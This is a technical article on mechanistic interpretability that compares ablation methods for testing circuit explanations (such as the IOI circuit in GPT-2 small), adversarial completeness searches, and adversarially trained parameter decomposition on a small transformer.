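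Later work supports part of the original guess. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied the rare IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit reproduced only 14.2% of these errors on a held-out set, because it usually gave the right name. The researchers searched for excluded heads that would restore the errors, and added 63 pairs of a head and a token position. The enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, and its agreement with the model on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

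They then tested whether the object matters. On the 137 errors that the enlarged circuit newly reproduced, they replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what those heads read when the object was "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 cases. In 68 of those, the correction disappeared if they held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed. So the excluded heads pass information about the object into the circuit, and the published explanation omits this. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters, so it doesn't establish that romance is the cause.

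### Choosing the replacement that hurts least

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search in the opposite direction. They want to know how well the model could do without a component, so they replace its activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[\, L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big) \right]$$

Here $M_a(x)$ is the model's output on $x$ when the component has the value $a$, and $L$ measures how much that output differs from the original output $M(x)$. Gradient descent improves $a$, starting from the component's mean activation.

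Their reason is that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It can remove information the component carried about the current input (deletion), or it can insert false information (spoofing). The false information can make the model treat the input like a different one, or can conflict with the other components so badly that later activations stop making sense. The docstring circuit's prediction of "file" looks like spoofing, because the word came from the corrupted prompt.

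Suppose a component can take three values, and inserting them on every input gives average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. Drawing a value at random for each input gives an average loss of 0.6. Optimal ablation chooses the value that gives 0.2, and an adversary chooses the one that gives 1.1. None of the three constants carries information about the current input, so each deletes the component's information equally completely. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above 0.2 to spoofing. By the same reasoning, optimal ablation never does more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation, because the average loss over several values cannot be lower than the lowest loss among them. Some spoofing may remain even at the optimum, because every possible value may mislead the model a little.

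For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation caused 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resample ablation and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, each found by optimizing for its own type of ablation, optimal ablation gave a divergence 88% lower than resample ablation and 32% lower than patching from matched prompts.

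Li and Janson also use circuits that researchers found by hand to check the measure. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other types of ablation, a search found smaller circuits with a divergence 84 to 85% lower. If careful manual work captures the important components, a measure under which those circuits are nearly optimal is more believable.

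On this view, an adversary that chooses replacements mainly measures how badly a circuit can be spoofed. This criticism is fair when the question is how much information a component supplies, but weaker when the adversary is used to test a claim that a component is irrelevant. If nothing in the circuit depended on the component, directly or indirectly, no replacement value could change the circuit's output. Successful spoofing therefore shows that the circuit depends on the component, though perhaps only for information that stays constant throughout the task.

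Choosing the least damaging replacement has a drawback too, because it can hide parts missing from the circuit. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head IOI circuit with three types of replacement. With resample ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 91% of the prompts the model got right and 41% of those it got wrong. With optimal ablation, it agreed on nearly all the prompts the model got right but only 10% of those it got wrong. The learned constants used in optimal ablation made the circuit better at the task than the model itself, and therefore a poor match for it.

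The objective used to train the constants may also matter. Li and Janson minimize the difference from the model's own predictions. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues instead minimize the task loss, for up to 1,000 training steps per component. The task loss rewards constants that favor the correct answer even where the model is wrong.

### How much the type of ablation changes a score

A published score can change a great deal even when nobody is trying to make it worse. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such score:

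- how finely the researcher divides the model
- whether the ablation applies to nodes, edges or whole paths
- what the replacement value is
- which token positions it affects
- whether the experiment destroys the signal in a clean run or restores it in a corrupted one
- whether it targets the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

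The IOI circuit originally scored 87%, but some of the other choices gave scores below 0%. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit specifies, lowered the score. The score was higher when the giver's name came first in the sentence, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations. Wang's team averaged the logit differences over all prompts before taking the percentage, but taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging those gives a substantially higher score.

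The most extreme change was in a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that identifies which sport a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced the original work's mean ablation with resample ablation, the share of correct answers fell to zero. They point out that this does not refute the original work, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

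The right type of ablation depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include the mechanism that determines that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if it should only pick the right name once that is determined. The same distinction applies to the million pairs. Matched prompts test whether the circuit can choose between names in a given sentence, while mixed prompts also require it to work despite information about another place and another object. A circuit can therefore fail on mixed prompts and still be a good explanation of how the model chooses between names in a given sentence.

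Changing the ablation can also change which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made variants of known circuits by swapping some components for others while keeping the size the same. They then measured how often the circuit with the better KL score matched fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. For pairs of greater-than variants, this happened 4.4% of the time with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. But zero ablation can also be the more reliable choice. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and a variant, it favored the worse-matching circuit only 3.9% of the time, compared with 33.9% for mean ablation.

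Geng and colleagues attribute this to "context distortion". The components inside the circuit receive altered inputs, so a circuit can score well partly because it happens to cope with the alteration. They selected 100 persistent errors of this kind and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the model's original signals. One weakness is that the study also judges the circuits' answers under resample ablation, so some of the apparent errors under mean and zero ablation may only reflect disagreement between types of ablation.

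The choice of corrupted input matters less in some settings. *Induction Meets Biology*, a 2026 study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, compared four ways of corrupting the input and concluded that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed.

### Optimizing the replacement directly

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a gradient search for the replacement activations that most damage a circuit in a language model. Reversing the sign in Li and Janson's objective would turn their method into such a search. For inputs, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses adversarial examples to show that the interpretable networks researchers substitute for a model are fragile.

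The hard part is deciding which replacement values to allow. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions already push activations outside their natural distribution, and that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. In constructed examples, such activations can switch on pathways that are inactive in normal runs. An optimizer would probably find these pathways, and a failure caused this way would be weak evidence about how the model normally works. Resampling reduces the problem, but mixing activations from two prompts can still create combinations that the model never produces. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases in which researchers know whether an intervention is misleading, and uses them to score detection methods.

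Two approaches do not search directly over replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks proofs that a circuit stays faithful under every replacement that a continuous range of inputs can produce. The optimizer in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead varies how much of each component remains.

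## Searching for the worst set of parts to remove

An adversary can also attack a circuit by choosing which components to remove. An early example is the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, which searches for the heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model makes the two differ most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead searches over the components outside the claimed set, using masks that an optimizer can adjust gradually, and finds a different kind of error.

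### The greedy completeness search

Wang and colleagues remove a set $K$ of heads from both the circuit $C$ and the model $M$, then compare their average logit differences, $F$. The gap, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$, is the incompleteness score. If the score is high for even one $K$ inside the circuit, the circuit is incomplete.

The team first tried ten random subsets of the 26-head IOI circuit, and then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Every score was small, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built $K$ one head at a time:

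1. Start with an empty $K$.
2. Draw ten heads at random from those still in the circuit.
3. Try removing each of the ten, and add the one with the largest effect to $K$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

Choosing five heads this way takes 50 trials, whereas the circuit has 65,780 subsets of five heads. The team ran the procedure ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from intermediate rounds.

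The highest score was 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference and almost as large as the intact circuit's logit difference of 3.10. One of the sets contains only four heads: one that opposes the correct answer, one induction head, and both heads that pass information about a token to the next position. Another contains seven heads from six of the circuit's seven classes. Because the sets mix so many roles, Wang and colleagues could not work out what the circuit was missing.

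The circuit looked much more complete than the naive circuit under random and whole-class removals, but both had similarly large scores under the greedy search. A worst-case score can therefore show that two explanations fail somewhere without showing which is closer to the truth.

It is unclear exactly what the search optimized. According to the text, it maximized the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own performance and uses the full model only at the end, to decide which sets to keep. A search that directly maximized the disagreement between the circuit and the full model might find worse sets. Either way, 3.09 is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

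A greedy search can also miss heads that matter only in combination. Suppose any one of three heads can copy the name, and the circuit includes two of them. Removing either one changes neither the circuit's output nor the model's, so step 3 does not favor it. Removing both would break the circuit but not the model, which would reveal the missing third head.

### Cheaper completeness tests

Later researchers have mostly used tests that need less computation. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applies the incompleteness score to a Llama-7B circuit for keeping track of entities in a text, sampling groups of components instead of checking every subset. Some scores were high, which the paper attributes to additional heads involved in the task, possibly including backups. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) removes only whole classes of heads, one of the two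 ways of choosing removals that had made Wang's circuit look complete. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies addition problems in which every answer is one too high. When the same components were removed from both, the model usually performed slightly worse than the circuit, and the paper concludes that the circuit is partially complete.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) both measure completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model. Chen and colleagues prefer this criterion because a small sample of subsets can give an unreliable estimate.

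Removing the whole circuit tests only the case $K = C$, which can miss a backup. Suppose component S detects the repeated name, and then either A or B copies the other name. A researcher claims that the circuit is S and A. Removing S and A from the model also disables B, which depends on the signal from S, so the behaviour disappears and the circuit looks complete. Removing only A from both the circuit and the full model exposes the error, because the model can still use B. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small probably fit this pattern, since they likely depend on the same signal about the repeated name as the regular name movers.

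### Masks for the discarded components

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* leaves the claimed components in place and attacks the rest. For each input, a separate network gives every component a causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1 that predicts how much of the component the model needs. The adversary then chooses another number from 0 to 1, called the source $r$. Together they determine the component's mask:

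$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

The mask can take any value from $g$ to 1. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1, so the adversary cannot change the component.

The claim is that the masked model gives approximately the same output as the original for every choice of sources. To test it, the adversary looks for

$$\max_{r \in [0,1]^n} D\big(P \,\|\, Q_r\big)$$

where $P$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens, $Q_r$ is the masked model's, $D$ is the KL divergence and $n$ is the number of sources. The adversary also controls what is left of each weight matrix after subtracting all the components. This remainder always has a causal importance of 0, so a decomposition cannot pass by leaving part of the mechanism there.

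The paper decomposes a four-layer model into 38,912 pieces. With a separate source for each piece at each token position, an input of 512 tokens has about 20 million sources. Trying removals one at a time would be hopeless, but a single backward pass through the network shows how the divergence responds to every source at once. The optimizer uses these derivatives in projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, an adversary moves uphill:

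1. Run the original model and save its output probabilities.
2. Choose a starting value for every source.
3. Convert the sources into masks, run the masked model, and compute the KL divergence from the saved probabilities.
4. Compute the derivative of the divergence with respect to each source.
5. Move each source in the direction that increases the divergence.
6. Set any source below 0 to 0 and any source above 1 to 1. This is the projection.
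7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a fixed number of steps, then compute the divergence with the final masks.

The model's weights and the causal importances stay fixed throughout. As a rule of thumb, the team keeps the number of steps times the learning rate at about 2, so a source that moves by roughly the learning rate at each step can cross its whole range twice. More steps at a lower rate let the adversary tune the masks more precisely. The team also makes the adversary share its sources across many inputs, so that it can't exploit the peculiarities of a single input.

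### One update with two components

Suppose a model chooses between "Mary" and "John", and its logit difference is

$$\ell = 2 + 3m_A - 3m_B.$$

With both masks at 1, the logit difference is 2 and the probability of "Mary" is 0.881. A researcher claims that the model needs only 20% of component A and none of component B. The adversary starts with sources of 0.25 and 0.6, and uses a learning rate of 1.5.

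| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal importance | 0.2 | 0 |
| Starting source | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Starting mask | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Derivative of the divergence | −0.189 | 0.236 |
| Source after the step | −0.033 | 0.954 |
| Source after projection | 0 | 0.954 |
| New mask | 0.2 | 0.954 |

The starting masks give a logit difference of 1.4, a probability of 0.802 for "Mary" and a divergence of 0.022. With two tokens, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit difference is the masked model's probability minus the original's, which is 0.802 − 0.881 = −0.079. For A, we multiply this derivative by 3, and also by 0.8 because the source controls only the upper 80% of A's range. For B, we multiply the derivative by −3.

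After one update, the logit difference is −0.26, so "John" now has the higher logit. The divergence has risen to 0.436. A second update pushes B's source to 1, which gives the largest possible divergence, 0.500.

The result of the search depends on where it starts. If the initial logit difference is above 2, the adversary increases it by keeping A and removing B, and stops at a logit difference of 5, where the divergence is only 0.237. If every source starts at 1, the masked model is identical to the original, so the divergence is at its minimum, all the derivatives are zero, and the search never moves. Starting from several different points reduces both risks.

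### One point, random points and the worst point

The permitted sources for two components form a square, and those for $n$ components form an $n$-dimensional cube. Causal-importance masking uses the causal importances as masks, which tests only the corner where every source is 0. This extends the standard test's all-at-once removal to components that may be partly important. Stochastic masking draws each source uniformly between 0 and 1, so it samples the interior of the cube. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which the adversarial method builds on, uses these random masks. Adversarial masking searches the whole cube for the worst point.

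In the two-component example, the divergence is 0.016 with causal-importance masking, averages about 0.06 with random masks, and reaches 0.500 with the worst mask. It is low with causal-importance masking because removing most of A and all of B changes the logit difference by only 0.6. The average is low because random masks usually keep similar amounts of A and B.

The worst point here is a corner, because the logit difference is linear in the masks and the divergence curves upwards on both sides of its minimum. In a real network, removing part of a component can be worse than removing all of it, so the search has to include partial masks too. Random masks rarely come close to a corner when there are many components. With 20 components, the chance that every source lands within 0.1 of a particular corner is 1 in $10^{20}$.

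Merging A and B into one component would shrink the permitted region to a line on which their contributions always cancel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that masking small pieces separately is therefore stricter than masking the larger components they belong to.

A gradient search may fail to find the permitted masks that do the most damage. Suppose the claim discards ten components, and the model answers correctly as long as their masks add up to at least 1. Causal-importance masking exposes the error immediately, because it removes all ten components and destroys the answer. Random masking will almost certainly miss the error, because ten random masks add up to less than 1 only about once in 3.6 million draws. A gradient search that starts from random masks will almost always miss it too, because small changes to those masks don't affect the output, so all the derivatives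 are zero.

A simple precaution is to start one of the searches with every source at 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also monitors the losses under random and causal-importance masking, but treats the adversarial loss as the main measure of faithfulness.

### Cancelling, joint and redundant components

Whether a search finds an error depends on how the components combine. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input adds to the effect, so removing one weakens it. Two contributions that cancel fit none of these, because removing one can make the effect stronger.

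The table compares three tests on cancelling, AND and OR structures. The first row uses the earlier example in which a kept component contributes 2 and two discarded ones contribute +5 and −5. In the other rows, the model outputs 1 when the gate is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and the claim keeps A but discards B. Each entry is the largest error the test can find.

| Structure | Remove all discarded parts | Worst masks on discarded parts | Completeness search |
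|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling: +5 and −5 discarded | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AND: A kept, B discarded | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: A kept, B discarded | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND gate, discarding B breaks the circuit, so the standard test detects the error without any search. The completeness test also detects it when $K$ is empty, because it then compares the intact circuit with the intact model.

Only the mask adversary detects the cancelling pair, by removing one member and keeping the other. The completeness search never removes either member from the model.

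With the OR gate, the results are reversed. A is in the claimed set, so its mask stays at 1 and the output is correct whatever the adversary does to B. No search over these masks can reveal that B is missing from the set. The completeness search removes A from both the circuit and the model, after which the circuit outputs 0 and the model, which still has B, outputs 1.

If the claim discards both A and B, removing all the discarded components does expose the error. A claim about an OR gate must therefore keep at least one branch to pass the mask test, but it can keep either A or B alone. Chen and colleagues argue that such incomplete circuits are one reason a search can return different circuits on different runs.

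### Finding redundancy by restoring components

Chen and colleagues propose a way to find OR gates without searching over subsets. They build one circuit by corrupting parts of a clean run and another by restoring parts of a corrupted run. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, changing a single input to an OR gate has an effect only when the input is restored, while for an AND gate it has an effect only when the input is corrupted. Chen and colleagues therefore classify edges found only by restoring as OR, edges found only by corrupting as AND, and edges found both ways as ADDER.

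They tested this classification on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For OR edges, removing one had little effect on the KL divergence. For AND edges, removing one had about as much effect as removing two. For ADDER edges, removing two had much more effect than removing one. These results fit the definitions. However, if one of the two circuits is much larger, the method misclassifies some ADDER edges as AND or OR edges, so the researchers use circuits with similar numbers of edges.

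Restoring components may still miss the IOI backup heads. Unlike the branches of a simple OR gate, which both carry the signal on an ordinary run, the backup name movers contribute little until the regular ones are gone. Their saved activations from an ordinary run may therefore not contain enough of the answer to restore it. Finding them may require removing the regular heads and then letting the model recompute everything downstream, as Wang and colleagues did.

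Redundancy also makes it harder to justify components that are already in a circuit, because removing a backup usually changes nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore say that a head belongs in the circuit if removing it matters once some other set has been removed. One such set is enough to justify keeping the head, just as one unfavorable set is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete. For one backup head, they first removed all the name movers and all the heads that oppose the correct answer. Removing the backup as well lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's original value.

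### A test of sufficiency

The mask test misses an omitted backup because it tests only sufficiency. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* defines mechanistic faithfulness as requiring that every set of components containing the important ones be enough to reproduce the output. In the OR example, A alone is enough, and so are A and B together. The claim therefore meets the definition even though B can also produce the answer without A.

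Whether this omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. Leaving out a dormant backup may be reasonable if the explanation is meant to describe what the model needs to answer an ordinary prompt. The omission is serious if someone plans to disable the behaviour by deleting A, because B would take over. Wang and colleagues suggest that the IOI backups may come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks that still work without them. They consider perfect redundancy unlikely across all of a model's training data, but more likely on a narrow set of prompts like those used in circuit studies.

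A researcher could test for both kinds of error by removing a set $K$ of claimed components, then comparing the model with and without masks on the components the explanation discards. For example, with A removed, masking B would change the output and reveal the backup. But the search would have to cover both $K$ and the masks, and removing claimed components may activate mechanisms the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

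The mask test also doesn't check whether the claimed components are necessary. If every causal importance is 1, every mask is 1 and the masked model is the original model, so the claim passes perfectly without explaining anything. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out the same problem with random masks and therefore adds a penalty for causal importances above 0.

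## Training a decomposition against adversarial masks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, describes a method that also runs the mask search during training, so that training can correct the faults the search finds. A test run after training can only reject the finished explanation. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because an earlier method already used APD.

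### Rank-one pieces of a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights instead of its heads or neurons. At many points in a network, a layer multiplies an activation vector by a weight matrix $W$. The method writes each such matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input with $v_c$, which measures how strongly the input points along $v_c$, and outputs that multiple of $u_c$. If $v$ is (3, 1) and $u$ is (1, 2), the input (1, 1) gives 3 + 1 = 4, so the piece outputs (4, 8). The input (1, −3) gives 0, so the piece outputs (0, 0). The remainder $\Delta$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the pieces.

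There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of pieces. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be split into one piece for each coordinate axis or one for each diagonal. If each input lies along one of the two coordinate axes, the first split needs only one piece per input, while the second needs both. Parameter decomposition looks for splits like the first, where few pieces matter on any one input.

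### From attributions to random masks

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component was a full set of weights for the whole network rather than a rank-one piece, and training pushed the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It then added up the *k* components with the largest estimates, ran the network with only those weights, and trained the components to make the output match the original network's. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three kinds of small artificial network, up to a small error.

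*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), published five months later by three of the same researchers, lists what limited APD. A hundred components take up a hundred times the memory of the network. The researcher has to choose *k* in advance, and APD worked only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

SPD needs less memory than APD because it uses rank-one pieces, each confined to a single matrix. A piece of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. For each piece, a small network predicts the piece's causal importance on the current input, which removes the need to choose *k*. SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with real ablations, by training the network to match the original under stochastic masks. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks, and in two harder ones where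 APD had failed.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to transformers. SPD's importance networks take a single number as input, which measures how strongly the input matches the piece. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", they would have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more when the model processes "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore let the importance networks attend to other tokens. In a small transformer trained to continue repeated patterns, they found the expected two-step circuit.

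Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's, and found 96 active pieces. With so little data, most of the pieces are not needed, and training can use them to build a new computation that gives the right answer. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the matrices at a time, so that the pieces of a substitute computation would not always be present together. VPD also masks random subsets of the matrices.

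### What random masks missed

When the Goodfire team applied SPD to language models, they saw problems that had not appeared in toy networks. An optimizer could find masks that made the decompositions' reconstruction "worse-than-random". VPD therefore adds these adversarial masks to the training loss.

Training adjusts the decomposition to reduce the loss caused by adversarial masks. In the earlier example, the model's output is 2 + 5 − 5 and the explanation discards the +5 and the −5. The adversary removes one of the two, which raises the loss. Gradient descent can lower the loss again by raising the causal importance of both pieces, which protects them from masking but incurs a penalty. It can also change the pieces themselves. If the +5 and −5 shrink together to 0, the total is still 2, and masking either piece no longer changes the output. A cancelling pair that only the decomposition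 introduced should therefore tend to disappear. If the model uses the two contributions separately on other inputs, shrinking them would raise the loss on those inputs, so they have to stay and count as important.

### The five loss terms

VPD trains the pieces and the importance predictor together on a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
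| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Total causal importance per token position | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Extra cost for pieces that are important often | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Mean squared size of the weights left over | 10,000,000 |

The random masks remain because training tends to stall early without them, and because training against an adversary alone might improve the worst case while worsening the average.

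The importance term sums the causal importances, each raised to a power $p$ that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at the start and 0.40 by the end, while an importance of 1 always adds 1. Early on, many pieces can therefore be slightly important with little penalty, which makes training easier. The pressure to bring small values down to exactly zero grows later.

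The frequency term deals with pieces that do two jobs. The team had noticed that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along $v$ and another when it pointed the opposite way. The importance term gives no reason to split such a piece, because one half or the other will be important just as often as the whole was. If $s$ is a piece's total importance over a batch, raised to the power $p$ as above, the two terms together charge it in proportion to

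$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s \log_2(1 + s).$$

A piece that is fully important at 1,000 positions receives a penalty of 5,984. Two pieces that are each important at 500 of those positions receive a combined penalty of 5,484, about 8% less. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* partly justifies this penalty with information theory, but says that experiments mostly guided the choice and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece is.

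The remainder gets its own penalty, even though the adversary can already mask it, because it can have any rank, unlike the pieces, and so could hold a lot of computation. The weight on this penalty looks very large because the squared differences are tiny, about 0.0000024 per parameter at the end of training. Its exact value matters little in practice, but the weight on the importance term needs careful tuning.

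The five terms do not include the loss under causal-importance masking, which removes all the unimportant pieces at once. The team left this loss out on purpose. When they included it, the decomposition scored almost perfectly under this masking, but they do not take such scores as a sign that the decomposition captured more of the model's computation. Christensen and Smith did train on this loss because it helped their decompositions converge.

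The importance predictor is a single eight-layer transformer, which replaces SPD's many small networks. It takes as input the model's activations at every position, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has. A predictor this powerful could in principle compute the answer itself and encode it in the choice of which pieces to keep. The adversary makes this difficult because it can switch the other pieces back on and corrupt the encoded answer.

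### An adversary that keeps its masks

A thorough search takes many gradient steps, so running one from scratch at each of VPD's 400,000 training steps would be very slow. VPD instead spreads the search over all of training. It carries the adversary's sources (the numbers from 0 to 1 that determine the masks) over from one batch to the next.

A batch contains 64 passages of 512 tokens. There is a source for every piece at every position, or about 1.3 billion in all. When a new batch arrives, the source for a given piece at position 10 of passage 3 keeps its value, although the text at that position is now different. Each training step then runs as follows:

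1. Predict the causal importances for the new batch and combine them with the stored sources to get masks.
2. Move the sources uphill on the KL divergence twice.
3. Compute the full loss with the resulting masks. Use its gradient to improve the pieces and the importance predictor, and to move the sources uphill a third time.
4. Keep the sources for the next batch.

With a learning rate of 0.01, a source moves by roughly 0.03 per batch, so it takes more than 30 batches to go from 0 to 1. It usually gets that far only if many different passages push it in the same direction. The stored adversary therefore tends to find faults that recur across texts and can rarely exploit the quirks of a single passage.

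The team calls this scheme efficient "but not principled". The stored sources could get stuck at a weak local maximum during training, and the adversarial loss would then be low even if much worse masks existed. To check the finished decomposition, the team starts from new sources, shares them across all the passages in a batch, and takes more steps. At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.24 under random masks, 0.57 under the stored adversary and 0.93 under a new one. Part of the gap between the two adversaries may exist because training masks only some of the matrices at a time, but the stored adversary's loss is clearly not an upper bound.

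### Why every subset has to work

VPD requires the important components to give the right output alongside any selection of the others, which rules out the lookup table described earlier. Suppose the model multiplies its input by 3. The lookup table has 1,000 components that each multiply by 3, one for each training input, and a last one that multiplies by −2,997, so that they add up to 3. For any training input, keeping only its own component gives the right answer. Keeping another of the 1,000 as well multiplies the input by 6.

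Random masks are enough to expose this lookup table. If every discarded component gets a random mask between 0 and 1, the multiplier is usually off by several hundred from the correct value of 3. The table is therefore a reason to test partial removals, which SPD already did. The reason to add an adversary is to catch subtler errors, such as the many small contributions in the earlier example, which nearly cancel under random masks.

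The same rule lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the set of pieces $S_1$ explains input $x_1$ and the set $S_2$ explains input $x_2$. If both explanations hold up whatever other pieces are present, then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2)$$

where $f(x)$ is the original model's output and $f(x \mid S)$ is its output with only the pieces in $S$. For $x_1$, the extra pieces in $S_2$ are just unimportant pieces that somebody left in. The same step can be repeated for more inputs, first to explain a narrow behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually, the team hopes, the whole model.

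This use of the method requires robustness only to the subsets that arise when researchers merge the important pieces of different inputs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible subsets. Bushnaq's team suggests that a better adversary might concentrate on these subsets. They do not know how much robustness merging requires, or whether their present decomposition has enough.

### The 67-million-parameter model

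The team trained a four-layer transformer on the Pile, a large collection of text and code, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. It did not decompose the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 pieces, 9,972 were "live", meaning their average causal importance exceeded one millionth. About 205 of the live pieces, or 2.1%, had a causal importance above zero at a typical token position. The first layer has 3,709 live pieces and the second has 848. The last layer uses the most at once, about 92 per position.

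The next table shows the model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) under different masks, without the remainder. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
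| Keep pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Causal importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping every piece leaves the loss almost unchanged, so the remainder contributes little to the model's performance. Keeping only the important pieces raises the loss by 0.23 to 0.31. At the upper end, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 27%. The damage looks worse in the last column because a model's loss falls quickly early in training and then very slowly, so a difference of 0.01 near the end corresponds to 18% of the training run.

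The only comparable figure the team found was for a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned directions. When the activations of one layer of GPT-4 were replaced with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million directions, the resulting model performed like one given 10% of GPT-4's training. VPD gets a similar figure while decomposing every layer, but the model is far smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would do on the same task.

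Random masks harm the model's performance less than removing all the unimportant pieces does. This is expected if those pieces still contribute a little, since a random mask keeps half of each one on average. The 205 pieces therefore approximate what the model uses at a position.

### Training without the adversary

To find out what the adversary contributes, the team repeated the training without the adversarial loss and kept everything else the same. When they compared the two decompositions at different source values, the one trained with the adversary had a lower cross-entropy loss. The improvement was largest when the sources were small, meaning the unimportant pieces were almost completely removed.

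This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training changes the result. Training on random masks alone almost never includes such near-total removals, whereas an adversary can push many sources towards 0 at once.

The same fact may also mean that the adversary helped mainly by exposing the decomposition to heavy removals of any kind, rather than by singling out damaging combinations. A third run could distinguish the two explanations by using random masks that are sometimes all close to 0, with no optimizer choosing them. The team also considers scores like low loss under near-total removal easy to achieve without faithfulness, although this score is more informative here than usual because neither run trained directly on it. But the adversary is meant to improve resistance to selective removals, in which some discarded pieces are removed and others stay, and a comparison at small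 source values does not measure how well the two decompositions resist those.

### The comparison with transcoders

The paper's largest comparison is with transcoders, which stand in for MLP layers and use only a few of their many units at a time. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, while each unit in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to several later layers. Researchers usually train both kinds to reproduce the MLPs' output activations. When Bushnaq's team replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder with the same number of active units, for all three ways of counting those units.

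That comparison favors VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, so the team also trained transcoders on the final output. A transcoder in a later layer can take as input either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A third option is to replace only one MLP and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A substitute that did exactly what the MLP does would perform about equally well in all three settings.

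| Method | Loss increase when tested as trained | Loss increase in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, activations with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
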